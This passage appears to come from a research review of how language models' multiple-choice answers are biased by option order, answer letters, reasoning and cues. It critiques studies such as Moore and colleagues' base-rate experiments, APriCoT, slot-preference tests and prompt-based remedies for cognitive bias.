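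On the larger set, shuffling the options changed GPT-5's accuracy from 98.8 to 98.7 percent and DeepSeek-R1's from 97.7 to 97.4 percent. Ku's other checks are more informative, because even a strongly biased model can keep the same accuracy after a random shuffle. No model chose some letters significantly more often than others. For the six stronger models, shuffling changed whether the answer was right on only 0.5 to 6.2 percent of questions.

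For two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, that figure was 25 to 30 percent. But about as many answers became right as became wrong, and when Ku asked each question five times in the same order, the models gave the same answer every time on only 35 to 45 percent of questions. Much of the apparent sensitivity to order was therefore random variation. The strong models scored so close to perfect that the test could hardly have revealed a bias that appears only on hard questions.

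Strong models are much less stable when they have to judge research. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published machine learning papers and added a methodological flaw to a copy of each, such as tuning one method more than the method it is compared with. The median edit changed only 2 percent of the text. Models saw both versions in one order and then in the other, and had to choose the sounder one each time.

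Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 66 percent of the time when each order was counted separately, but it was right in both orders for only 43 percent of the 1,858 pairs. These figures imply that it was right in exactly one order for about 46 percent of pairs and wrong in both for about 11 percent. Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9 percent of pairs.

When models were right in only one order, it was usually the one with the original design first, which suggests that order affected their answers. Inconsistency alone would not show this, because a model that guessed at random would be right in exactly one order half the time. Ebadian and colleagues had removed pairs that some models solved in both orders, so the rates of inconsistency are probably higher than they would be for a more ordinary set of designs.

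A simple preference for the first option does not seem to explain the results. Ebadian and colleagues had another model read the reasons given in cases where a model was right in only one order. In 92 percent of those cases, Opus 4.6 had identified the planted flaw. It could recognize the flaw after reading the sound design, but when the flawed design came first, it often missed the flaw or did not count it as one. In one pair, a model called the exclusion of certain failures a red flag in one order and praised it in the other for isolating the effect under study. The researchers have no firm explanation, but suggest that reading the flawed design first distorts how a model judges the sound one.

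Order also affected the reasoning when it did not change the answer. Among pairs that a model judged correctly in both orders, several models were less confident and reasoned longer when the original came second. The pattern was strongest in the Claude Opus models, visible in GPT-5.5 and much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Five models reasoned longer even where their stated confidence stayed the same, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the loss of confidence.

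This adds another possible explanation for the link between length and position bias. An unfavorable order can make a comparison harder for the model, which then writes more and is also more likely to choose wrongly. The longer reasoning would then be a result of the order effect, not its cause.

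## Built-in preferences for answer labels

Reordering the options also changes their letters, so some of what looks like order bias may be a preference for certain letters. Moore and colleagues call a label's share of this preference its base-rate probability. In their 2024 tests, every model preferred A, and some scored far better on questions whose correct answer was A. A follow-up found that a chain of thought made the model's answers follow its base rates more closely, but that finding depends heavily on how the researchers measured the preference.

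### Measuring a preference without a question

Moore and colleagues wrote a multiple-choice control prompt with nothing in it that could favor one option. It begins "Select an answer choice", lists four labeled options that each contain only the word "choice", and ends with "the best answer choice is (", so the next token should be a letter. They included this much text because an "A" after an empty prompt might just be the article at the start of an English sentence.

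The list still has an order, so they ran the prompt with the labels in all 24 possible orders and took the average:

base rate of A = (1/24) × sum over the 24 orders of P(A | control prompt in that order)

Each letter appears in each of the four positions six times. If a model only favors whatever comes first, the four letters will have equal base rates. Unequal base rates therefore point to a preference for the letters themselves.

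The control prompt treats the four letters alike, so the preference must come from the model rather than the prompt's author. Training text is one likely source. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions that "A" may be a more common token in English than "D". A differently worded control prompt might still give somewhat different base rates.

The favored letter also varies between models. When the same study placed the correct answers to questions about teaching in each position in turn, some models were biased against D rather than towards A. D was always last, so this bias may have been against the last position, not the letter. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) separated the two effects by also listing the options as D, C, B, A. The vision-language model LLaVA-v1.5-13B still favored A wherever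 it appeared, especially on harder questions. InternVL2.5-8B had only a slight bias towards A.

Buchanan and Foster ran a similar check on newer models by offering each of 170 investment portfolios against itself. Their index is

R = 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B))

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when one label takes all the probability. Nine of the twelve models averaged below 0.1, among them GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An index of 0.1 means a split of 95 to 5 between two identical options. Llama 3.1 8B was the most even-handed at 0.836, or about 58 to 42. Because A always came first, the index mixes letter and place. The researchers also tried random tokens as labels and saw no meaningful difference in their results, which suggests that place mattered more than the letter in this task.

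### Two ways to ask for an answer

Researchers can read a model's choice from its probabilities in two ways, and Moore and colleagues expected base rates to bias only one of them. In their example question, the model must choose the most common element in the Jovian planets (Jupiter and the other giants) from (A) hydrogen, (B) helium, (C) carbon and (D) oxygen.

Cloze prompting, in which the model fills in a blank, is the first-token method described earlier. Here the prompt ends in "the best answer choice is (". Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 50 percent to A, 25 to B, 15 to C and 10 to D. Its answer is A, which is correct, but that could result from what it learned about hydrogen or from a preference for the letter A.

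Counterfactual prompting puts each letter into the prompt and measures the probability of the same next word every time. The model reads the question four times, with the endings "answer choice A is the", "answer choice B is the", and so on, and the researchers record the probability that the next word is "best". If that probability is 12 percent after A, 8 after B, 3 after C and 2 after D, the answer is again A. Only the ranking matters, and the numbers need not add up to 100 because they come from separate prompts.

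The second method needs four runs of the model instead of one, but no option gains from having a common token as its label, since every option's score is the probability of the same word. However, the model now reads the letter as part of the text, and the letter can still affect how likely "best" is to follow. Moore and colleagues found that it did, and rejected their hypothesis that counterfactual prompting would solve the problem.

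### Guessing A on a test

The 2024 study tested five models with up to about 11 billion parameters: GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and SOLAR. In all five, A had the highest base rate. Under cloze prompting, GPT-2 was right on almost every MMLU question whose answer was A and wrong on almost all the others, because it almost always chose A. Mistral and SOLAR showed the same pattern more weakly. In the two Llama models, accuracy barely depended on which letter was correct, even though they too preferred A in the control prompt.

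A simple way to see how a model can have a strong preference but rarely act on it is to add the preference to the evidence:

log-odds of A over C = evidence for A over C + ln(base rate of A / base rate of C)

Suppose the base rates are 55 percent for A and 15 percent for C. The last term is then ln(55/15), or about 1.3, and the model picks A unless the content favors C by odds of more than 3.7 to 1. Strong evidence for C easily exceeds those odds, but the model picks A when the content favors neither answer. Calibration methods try to subtract the last term. Real models may not simply add the two terms, but the sum fits the vision-language result, where the preference for A grew with difficulty.

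An ordinary test score can't distinguish a model that always chooses A from one that guesses at random, because both score about 25 percent. Moore and colleagues therefore made four versions of MMLU, which they call Nvr-X-MMLU. The correct answer is never A in the first version, never B in the second, and so on. A model's score is its lowest accuracy on the four versions.

Random guessing still scores 25 percent, but always choosing A now scores 0, because one version has no question with that answer. A model that never chooses A and guesses evenly among the other letters also scores lower than random guessing. In the version where B is never correct, the answer is A, C or D with equal probability. The model is always wrong when the answer is A and right a third of the time when it is C or D, so its accuracy is 2/9, or 22 percent.

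The table gives accuracy in percent, with cloze prompting first and counterfactual prompting second.

| Model | Never A | Never B | Never C | Never D | Ordinary MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.7 / 13.4 | 33.6 / 32.6 | 33.3 / 32.0 | 32.4 / 22.7 | 23.1 / 24.8 |
| Llama 2 | 31.4 / 23.8 | 39.8 / 27.0 | 34.6 / 20.1 | 41.7 / 30.8 | 34.8 / 26.0 |
| Llama 3 | 56.0 / 34.1 | 58.6 / 40.2 | 57.1 / 31.4 | 62.9 / 45.0 | 57.4 / 34.1 |
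| Mistral | 27.3 / 10.7 | 44.5 / 31.7 | 46.8 / 30.4 | 51.2 / 34.1 | 39.3 / 33.8 |
| SOLAR | 50.3 / 11.3 | 62.5 / 34.0 | 60.8 / 32.1 | 59.4 / 36.4 | 56.4 / 36.6 |

With cloze prompting, every model did worst when A was never correct. The gap was enormous for GPT-2 and small for Llama 3.

Counterfactual prompting made most of the models much less accurate. SOLAR fell from 56.4 to 36.6 percent on ordinary MMLU, and only Llama 3 stayed above 25 percent on all four altered versions. The method also didn't remove the models' preferences for certain letters. SOLAR scored 11.3 percent when A was never correct and 32 to 36 percent otherwise, not far from the 0 and 33 percent that a model would score by always answering A. Llama 3 did worst when C was never correct and best when D was never correct, so it seems to have favored C and avoided D under this method. A model's preferred letter can therefore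 change with the prompting method.

Moore and colleagues also correlated accuracy with base rates. For Mistral, the correlation was nearly perfect under cloze prompting and absent under counterfactual prompting. Yet Mistral's accuracy under counterfactual prompting dropped to 10.7 percent when A was never correct, so a weak correlation with base rates does not prove that a model treats the letters equally. This matters for the follow-up because its main evidence is a correlation of this kind.

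### Adding a chain of thought

*Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasoning stops a model from relying on its base rates. The study used the MMLU questions and one model, Llama 3.1 8B. For the baseline, the researchers scored the options by counterfactual prompting without any reasoning. In the reasoning condition, the model wrote up to 100 tokens of reasoning before they scored all four options, and they repeated this ten times per question.

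For each of the 57 subjects, they compared the base rates of the four letters with how often the model chose each letter. They converted each subject's correlation r with Fisher's transformation,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

averaged the results over subjects, and converted the average back into a single r. Its square, r², is the share of variance in the letter counts that the base rates account for. The table gives the results, including those for a remedy called APriCoT.

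| Method | Chains of thought per question | r² with base rates from cloze prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual prompting | 0 | 68% | 37.96% |
| With a chain of thought | 10 | 93% | 35.56% |
| APriCoT | 40 | 35% | 42.79% |

The target for an unbiased model is 8 percent, because MMLU's correct answers are not quite evenly spread across the letters. Averaged across subjects, 23.1 percent are A and 27.0 percent are D. A model that answered every question correctly would show the same unevenness.

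Adding a chain of thought moved the figure further from the target and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, or about 380 questions. The researchers think the stronger base-rate effect probably caused the drop in accuracy. These numbers come from the preprint. The abstract of the 2025 conference version makes the same claims and adds no models or figures.

### What the 93 percent means

Each subject's correlation compares only four pairs of numbers and measures how well they fit a straight line, whatever its slope, so the result doesn't mean that base rates determine 93 percent of the model's answers. With hypothetical base rates of 55 percent for A and 15 percent for each of the other letters, r² is 100 percent if the model chooses A on 19 percent of questions and the others on 27 percent each. It is also 100 percent if the model chooses A on 24.4 percent and the others on 25.2 percent each, which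 is almost perfectly balanced.

With only four points, a high correlation can also easily arise by chance. For a single subject, r has to exceed 0.95 in absolute value (an r² of about 90 percent) to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 57 subjects provide less evidence than 57 independent tests would, because the four base rates are the same in all of them. If the model avoids one letter throughout MMLU, the same chance correlation can appear in every subject.

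The sign of the correlation is a bigger problem for the idea of amplification. Once the model had reasoned, the correlation was negative, so the higher a letter's base rate, the less often the model chose it. Moore and colleagues call this an "anti-confirmation bias" and offer no mechanism. This result rules out the simplest account, in which the model starts out favouring a letter and then produces reasoning that leads it to choose that letter.

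The result also depends on which base rates are used. The 68 and 93 percent figures use base rates from cloze prompts, although the model answered through counterfactual prompts. When the researchers measured base rates with counterfactual prompts too, r² was 11 percent without reasoning, 0.08 percent with reasoning and 12 percent with APriCoT. By this measure, reasoning almost eliminated the link between base rates and answers. (One sentence of the preprint calls these cloze base rates, but its description of the calculation and its list of open questions both indicate counterfactual ones.)

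The matching measure predicts almost nothing, though we would expect it to predict better than the cloze base rates because it captures the model's preference in the same format as its answers. This suggests that the strong correlation may come from some other property of the four letters that correlates with their cloze base rates. The result is a real regularity in one model's answers, but it is weak evidence that reasoning amplifies a preference for a label.

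The reasoning was also very short. A hundred tokens is about 75 English words, and a model can use them up restating the question and discussing one or two options. If the text stops before it reaches a conclusion, the model has little reasoning to use when it scores the options, and its preferences for letters can affect the answer more. The accuracy of 35.56 percent is consistent with this, since it is only about ten points above guessing. Llama 3, the previous version of the model, scored 57.4 percent on MMLU in the 2024 study when it just filled in the letter.

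### Confirmation bias as an explanation

Moore and colleagues suspect that the model quickly settles on one option and that the chain of thought then reinforces it. They borrow Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow deliberation, and suggest that a chain of thought may look like deliberation while elaborating on an intuitive choice. They cite earlier studies by Turpin and colleagues and by Chua and colleagues, in which models rationalized answers that a cue had suggested.

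Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this mechanism more directly, although for beliefs about the content of an answer rather than its letter. They measured how probable three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters found the text of each option before any reasoning. The strength of the initial belief is the entropy of these probabilities, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

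H = −[P₁ ln P₁ + … + Pₙ ln Pₙ] / ln n

Four equally likely options give H = 1, which means no belief. If one option has a probability of 97 percent and the other three have 1 percent each, H is about 0.12, which means a strong belief.

On questions of everyday knowledge, Mistral 7B's reasoning was shorter when its initial belief was strong. More of the text explained the final answer, less of it explained why the alternatives were wrong, and the reasoning more often supported the initial answer. This pattern alone doesn't establish bias, because short reasoning that supports the initial answer is appropriate when the belief is strong because the answer is correct.

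The stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Wan and colleagues had one model answer using another model's reasoning. They kept only cases where the reasoning contained enough information to support an answer other than the answering model's own first choice. The table gives the percentage of these cases in which the answering model adopted the supported answer.

| Questions | Reasoning by | Answer by | Strong belief | Medium | Weak |
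|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge | Mistral | OLMo 2 | 50 | 64 | 78 |
| Everyday knowledge | OLMo 2 | Mistral | 51 | 72 | 83 |
| Social situations | Mistral | OLMo 2 | 42 | 43 | 57 |
| Social situations | OLMo 2 | Mistral | 38 | 57 | 70 |

Models with strong initial beliefs rejected the conclusion of another model's reasoning about half the time or more. Some of those rejections may have been right, because the count includes cases where the other model's answer was wrong. Splitting the cases by which model was correct would show how often models rejected a correct conclusion.

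Reasoning helped most on questions where the model's initial belief matters least. On algebra problems, it raised OLMo 2's accuracy from 24 to 53 percent and Mistral's from 22 to 34 percent. On everyday knowledge questions, it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 71 to 69 percent. When Wan and colleagues supplied facts that the models would otherwise have had to recall for one set of questions, Mistral's gain from reasoning rose from 3.5 to 7.4 points. OLMo 2's gain shrank slightly, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

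It is therefore plausible that a chain of thought often justifies the model's first answer. But unlike a belief about planets or social situations, a preference for the letter A provides no claim for the reasoning to support. The letter could still influence the model's first guess on a hard question, and the model would then justify that option's content. If so, the favored letter should gain answers, but in the follow-up it lost them. Recording the model's immediate choice on each question and checking whether it kept that choice after reasoning would test the explanation better than comparing letter counts across subjects.

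### Other evidence on reasoning and labels

The study by Li and colleagues, described earlier, is the closest to a large-scale check. In most of the models they tested, the gap between answer positions on MMLU shrank with reasoning, which suggests that reasoning doesn't generally reinforce a lean towards a letter.

Model size can't fully explain the disagreement, since Li and colleagues included an 8-billion-parameter model whose gap also shrank. A more likely reason is the way the models answered. In the study by Li and colleagues, the models wrote out their reasoning and then named a letter. Once a model has written that the answer is hydrogen, the letter follows from the text, and the letter's base rate has little effect. In the follow-up by Moore and colleagues, the model never named a letter, and its answer depended on small differences in the probability of a fixed word after a short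 piece of text.

Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment does support amplification in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B. It was the least biased of their models on identical portfolios, but after reasoning it strongly favored the first option, which was always labeled A. If Llama 3.1 favors A as the five earlier models did, reasoning pushed it towards A in the portfolio experiment and away from A on MMLU. The difference between the tasks may also explain this, since only the MMLU questions have correct answers.

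Neither study measured base rates over all label orders, so neither is a replication of the 93 percent figure. Together they make it unlikely that reasoning strengthens label preferences in general. It is safer to claim, as Moore and colleagues do in their abstract, that chain of thought tends to reinforce bias "under some prompting methodologies".

### Reasoning about one option at a time

APriCoT, short for Agnostically Primed Chain-of-Thought, is the remedy that Moore and colleagues propose. "Agnostically" means that the method starts the model off with every option in turn instead of letting it choose where to begin. For each question, it works as follows:

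1. Take the first option and have the model write up to 100 tokens on whether it is correct.
2. Measure the probability of the fixed word for that option only.
3. Repeat both steps until there are ten scores, and average them.
4. Do the same for the remaining options, and choose the one with the highest average.

In symbols, the score of option x is

score(x) = (1/10) × [P(fixed word | chain 1 about x, x) + … + P(fixed word | chain 10 about x, x)]

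In the planet example, the model writes ten short texts each about hydrogen, helium, carbon and oxygen. A text about helium affects only helium's score. With an ordinary chain of thought, a text that happened to start with helium and argue for it would influence all four scores.

Priming a model with an option resembles planting an answer, which can make the model argue for something wrong. APriCoT primes the model with every option, so this bias should largely cancel out. It will not cancel if the model can write a more persuasive case for one wrong option than for the others. This is a risk with popular misconceptions, because the model may produce many arguments for them.

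The method reduced r² from 93 to 35 percent and raised accuracy to 42.79 percent, 4.8 points above counterfactual prompting without reasoning. It also corrected more of the baseline's wrong answers than ordinary chain of thought did, and it changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The model chose each of the four letters about as often as that letter was correct, which is more direct evidence of balance than the correlation.

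Some bias probably remained with APriCoT. For each of 57 subjects, the researchers calculated how strongly the model's answers and the correct answers each correlated with base rates, then compared the two sets of correlations using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If there were no systematic difference, the test statistic would be around 827. It was 15 for ordinary chain of thought and 512 for APriCoT, a large improvement, but 512 still corresponds to a p-value of about .01 by the usual approximation.

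APriCoT needs 40 chains of thought per question, or over 600,000 for all of MMLU, while the ordinary method needs 10 per question. At 100 tokens per chain, that is up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning per question instead of 1,000. Both methods produce the same number of scores, because the ordinary method uses each chain to score four options.

The difference in token use also makes it hard to say why APriCoT works. It uses 100 tokens for each option, while an ordinary chain covers all four options in 100 tokens. The improvement may come from the extra tokens, from the priming, or from scoring each option only after its own text. Giving ordinary chains 400 tokens would equalize the amount of reasoning. Keeping the separate texts but scoring all four options after each one would isolate the effect of the separate scoring.

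The comparison also starts from a low baseline. Llama 3 scored 57.4 percent with plain cloze prompting and a single run per question, well above the 42.79 percent its successor scored with APriCoT. Someone who only wants correct answers from such a model has little reason to use 40 chains to repair a method that lowered accuracy. APriCoT would be more useful if it also improved on models that reason at full length and name their answer, which Moore and colleagues did not test.

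*More Bias, Less Bias* (2025) introduces BiasPrompting, a variant that takes less compute. It puts reasoning for all the options into one prompt and then has the model decide between them. It uses fewer tokens than a long chain of thought, and the paper reports that the models' answers became less sensitive to the order of the options. However, the model reads all the arguments together, so their order could affect its decision. APriCoT avoids this by scoring each option after its own text. Both methods need a fixed list of options, so neither applies directly to open-ended questions.

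## How to tell the kinds of bias apart

If a user writes "I think it's D" and a model wrongly answers D, the remark may have caused the mistake. But D is also the last option, and the model may favor that letter whatever the question is. It may also have found the text of that option convincing. One answer fits all of these explanations, so researchers have to change the prompt to find out which is right.

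### Three tests

Researchers can delete a cue, but they can only change the order of the options or the wording of a question. A label preference remains even when they delete the question. Each of these facts suggests a test:

1. Remove the cue and change nothing else. If the model stops answering D, the cue caused the error.
2. Permute the options, still without the cue. If the model follows the same text to its new place, it has made a plain error. If it stays with the last option, labeled D, it is responding to the place or the letter.
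3. Blank the question and the text of the options. If the model still chooses D more than its share, the preference does not depend on any question.

Researchers need many questions for the first two tests and many repetitions for the third, because any single answer may change by chance. Blanking the question also doesn't measure how often a preference affects answers in practice, since the Llama models' preference for A hardly affected their MMLU results.

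### Letter or position

Permuting the answer options usually changes both the position and the letter of each option. In *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering from scientific papers, a system answered 50 questions and chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Its accuracy of 84 percent did not reveal this skew. Because D always came last, the researchers could not tell whether the system favored the letter or the position. They moved the answer texts between the lettered positions and took a majority vote over three orders, which can reduce either preference but does not show which one the system has.

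*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* found that some models avoided D, but it has the same limitation, as its researchers acknowledge. To separate letter bias from position bias, researchers have to vary the letters independently of the positions. Suppose a model chooses between two identical options, so that the content favors neither. The labels run A, B in half the prompts and B, A in the other half. The table gives invented results for three models.

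| Model prefers | Chooses A when A is first | Chooses A when A is second | Letter effect | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter A | 80% | 80% | 30 points | 0 points |
| The first place | 80% | 20% | 0 points | 30 points |
| Both | 80% | 50% | 15 points | 15 points |

The letter effect is the average of the two percentages minus 50, and the position effect is half the difference between them. In the usual order, all three models choose A 80 percent of the time, so running more prompts in that order would not help distinguish them.

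Studies with real models disagree about whether an option's label or its position has the larger effect. *GYROval* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment that moved the option letters between positions and found that the letters mattered more. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, reached the opposite conclusion using multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. With the question hidden, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2 percent of the time with Latin letters as labels, 9.8 percent with Cyrillic letters and 9.0 percent with digits. It chose the last option 41.5, 47.7 and 31.0 percent of the time, respectively, so the labels still affected how strongly it favored the end of the list.

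However, each of Ovcharov's sets of labels begins with the first member of a familiar series. A model that avoids whatever label starts a series would therefore behave the same way as one that avoids the first position. Listing the options as D, C, B, A, as in the vision-language study described earlier, would distinguish the two.

### Taking the labels away

A substitute label can introduce its own bias, so removing the original labels may be less simple than it looks. *ABCD* (2026) gave every option the same mark, and its results suggest that "X" is a poor choice, possibly because people often use it to mark wrong answers.

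Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, removed the option labels, shuffled the options, or did both. For Claude 3 Haiku, either change alone spread its choices more evenly across the answer positions and left its MMLU accuracy close to the original 67.6 percent. With both changes, accuracy fell to 23.8 percent, about the same as guessing. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 84.9 to 25.5 percent. They interpret the low scores as what the models truly know without helpful cues. A scoring failure seems much more likely, because a model that knows most of the answers should not drop to chance when it can still read every option.

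Labels also matter when models write questions. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write questions with four options and recorded where each model put the correct one. On labeled questions about school knowledge, the Llama models tended to put it at A, the Qwen and DeepSeek models at B, and the Gemini models at B or C. Almost all the models put it at D too rarely. A model that favors B when answering would therefore score higher on a test written by a model that tends to put the correct answer there.

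Nine of the ten models put the correct answer first more often without labels than with them. DeepSeek-Reasoner did so 55.2 percent of the time without labels and 28.5 percent with them. Across all the models, the odds of the correct answer being first were 76 percent higher without labels. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which put 48.5 percent of its correct answers third.

Position bias can therefore exist without letter labels, and in most of these models the labels partly counteracted it. But writing a question differs from answering one, since a model may put the correct answer first simply because it works out that answer before making up the wrong ones.

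### Slot preferences on blank prompts

Jeong and colleagues also measured which slot a model favors when there is no question to answer. They prompted each model 1,000 times to choose one option from a set of randomly generated letters, and counted how often it chose each slot. Because the options change at random, any meaning they happen to have should average out.

With four options, the GPT and Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash most often chose the first, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the last. With five options, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the end of the list instead, and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards the middle. A slot preference measured with one number of options may therefore not hold for another.

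Slot preferences can also strongly affect answers to real questions. When Jeong and colleagues moved the correct answers to the slots each model had chosen least often on the test itself, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.0 to 53.3 percent. The other three models they tested lost 2 to 6 points.

### The sum test

Ovcharov hid the question but left the options readable, so a model could score well by using the text of the options or by favoring the slot that happened to hold the correct answer. To separate these two causes, Ovcharov put the correct answer in each of the four slots in turn and added up the four accuracies.

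Suppose a model ignores what the options say and chooses A, B, C and D at rates of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. When the correct answer is at A, the model is right 40 percent of the time, because that is how often it chooses A. Its accuracy is 30 percent when the answer is at B, 20 percent at C and 10 percent at D. In general, for a model that ignores the options' content,

accuracy with the answer in slot j = rate at which the model chooses slot j

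The model always chooses one of the four slots, so the rates add up to 1, and so must the accuracies:

0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1

The average accuracy is then 25 percent, the same as chance, no matter how uneven the model's preference is. If the correct answer were always at A, this model would score 40 percent.

A sum clearly above 1 shows that the model's choices depend on the options' text in a way that favors the correct answer. For example, accuracies of 0.55, 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25 add up to 1.6, for an average of 40 percent. The best and worst slots are still 30 points apart, so the model would be both using the text and favoring early slots. A sum of exactly 1 is less conclusive, because the text could help the model on some questions and mislead it equally on others.

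Ovcharov ran the test on 400 questions, after filtering out those that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone.

| Model | Gap between best and worst slot | Sum of accuracies | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 18.0 points | 1.085 | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 points | 1.427 | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 points | 2.009 | 50.2% |

Nova Pro, an Amazon model, had a slot preference but no clear ability to use the text, since its average accuracy across the four slots was within the margin of error of 25 percent, the rate expected by chance. Sonnet was right 12.2 percent of the time when the answer was at A and 65.0 percent when it was at D, but its average was high enough to show that it also used the text. GPT-5.6 had almost no slot preference and answered half the questions correctly without seeing them.

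The options in this examination are full legal statements, and some wrong ones don't sound like law. In a question about what a child under 14 may do independently, the correct option is to carry out "minor everyday transactions", a phrase from the civil code, while a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various". In a set of Swiss law questions, the options, such as "i and iii", only refer to statements in the question, and Sonnet and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8 percent with the question hidden. A blank prompt for measuring label preferences therefore has to leave out the question and use empty or random options.

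When researchers have only one order of options, they can still estimate what a slot preference would earn:

expected score = sum over slots of (share of the model's choices × share of correct answers)

Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2 percent on 7,886 questions it couldn't see. It answered A 92 percent of the time, and A was correct for 29 percent of the questions, so its slot preference alone would produce a score of 28.7 percent. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model was reading the options. In Buchanan and Foster's test with identical portfolios, the same model chose A and B almost equally often, so its preference evidently depends on the prompt.

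### A preference that looks like resistance

A strong letter preference can also make a model seem to resist cues. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma-2-2B to give the letter named by a cue about as often with the cue as without it. A model that always answers D meets this aim perfectly, because no cue changes its answer. The trained model moved partway toward this, answering D on 54 percent of test questions without a cue. Its accuracy on those questions hardly changed (45.4 percent before training and 45.8 after), so accuracy alone would not have revealed the preference.

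Gupta and colleagues take questions that a model answers correctly without a cue, add a cue towards a wrong option, and count how often the model switches to that option. A model that always answers D would never switch, even though it does not evaluate the cues. On 100 questions with evenly spread correct answers, it would get only the 25 whose answer is D right. The misleading cues on those 25 questions would all name A, B or C, and the model would still answer D.

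A weaker preference for D can distort the count in another way. Suppose a model correctly answers B on the clean prompt, but a cue towards A makes it less sure, so it defaults to D. The cue caused this error, but the usual count leaves it out because the model did not choose A.

To correct for both problems, the stricter count treats every wrong answer as following the cue and leaves out questions whose correct answer is the letter the model most often gives without a cue. The table shows the share of cue-following that training appeared to remove when the cue came after the answer options.

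| Method of counting | Cue just after the options | Cue at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cued wrong answer counts | 54% | 38% |
| Every wrong answer counts | 39% | 28% |
| Every wrong answer counts, without questions whose answer is the favored letter | 18% | 10% |

Most of the apparent resistance at these two positions disappeared. Chua and colleagues' method, which fine-tunes a model on its own answers to clean prompts, removed 40 and 18 percent by the usual count, less than this training did. By the stricter count, it removed 36 and 14 percent, at least as much as this training.

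Some improvements remain under the stricter count. Llama 3.1 8B, trained in the same way as Gemma, had no strong letter preference, and the stricter count lowered its reductions only from 75 to 63 percent just after the options and from 62 to 51 percent at the end.

Gupta and colleagues had not planned the stricter count in advance, but a separate check supports their explanation. They adjusted the original Gemma's letter probabilities so it gave each letter about as often as the trained model did, without teaching it anything about cues. On held-out biases, the trained model followed cues 12 points less often than the model trained with Chua and colleagues' method. When they compared each trained model with an original adjusted to match its letter frequencies, that advantage shrank to 2.5 points.

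## Remedies that need no training

Users of a trained model can change the prompt, run the model more than once, or adjust its answer probabilities. An instruction to ignore a biasing feature leaves the feature in the prompt and relies on the model to discount it, whereas rewriting the prompt removes it. For order and label biases, researchers either vary the order and combine the answers, or estimate the model's preference for particular positions or labels and divide the answer probabilities by it.

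### Instructions to think or to ignore the bias

In *Mitigating Prompt-Induced Cognitive Biases in General-Purpose AI for Software Engineering*, Sovrano, Dominici and Bacchelli (2026) tested common instructions on PROBE-SWE, a benchmark of software development dilemmas. Each dilemma has two versions that differ only in a biasing remark, such as one that calls keeping passwords in plain text "so much easier to manage, right?" A program in the logic language Prolog checks that both versions have the same correct answer. A model counts as sensitive to the bias if it chooses differently in the two versions.

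The remarks cover eight biases. Anchoring, availability, confirmation and framing came up earlier, although framing here means loaded wording, such as calling an early release "exciting", rather than two equivalent descriptions of the same thing. The other four are bandwagon (favoring popular choices), hindsight (being influenced by knowing how things turned out), hyperbolic discounting (preferring quick benefits to larger later ones) and overconfidence (unwarranted certainty).

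Six inexpensive models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.3 70B, answered 2,368 pairs of dilemmas, five times per version.

| Added instruction | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| Reason step by step | 16.1% |
| Explain why the decision might be biased | 13.3% |
| Avoid cognitive biases | 10.3% |
| Act as an unbiased engineer | 10.2% |
| Act as an unbiased engineer and avoid cognitive biases | 8.3% |
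| State the relevant best practices, then use them to decide | 7.2% |
| State and use best practices, and avoid cognitive biases | 6.3% |

None of the common instructions significantly reduced any single bias once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Combining the two instructions about being unbiased had a significant effect only when the researchers pooled the results for all the biases and models.

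Sovrano and colleagues compared longer reasoning with brief reasoning, not with none, because their prompt without an added instruction already asked for a short explanation before the decision. The increase they found with step-by-step reasoning therefore may not contradict Feng and colleagues, who found that a chain of thought usually weakens a cue. An unguided chain of thought made sycophancy worse in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), but in *Room to Reconsider* (2026), self-correction outweighed giving in to users' objections when models had room to finish their reasoning. Given these mixed results, telling a model to think is not a dependable way to reduce the effect of cues.

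Sovrano and colleagues suspect that a biasing remark leads the model to skip the general principles that should decide the question. Their instruction has the model first state the best practices that apply, such as putting security requirements ahead of speed improvements, and then use them to justify its decision. Combined with the warning about cognitive biases, this instruction halved the rate of changed answers. The reduction was significant for six of the eight biases. It was not significant for anchoring, and hindsight bias did not improve and sometimes got worse.

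Hindsight bias fell the most when the researchers supplied rules from the Prolog programs instead of asking the model for best practices. This may be because a model that knows how a project turned out can choose practices that justify the outcome. Someone who already has agreed rules should probably put them in the prompt.

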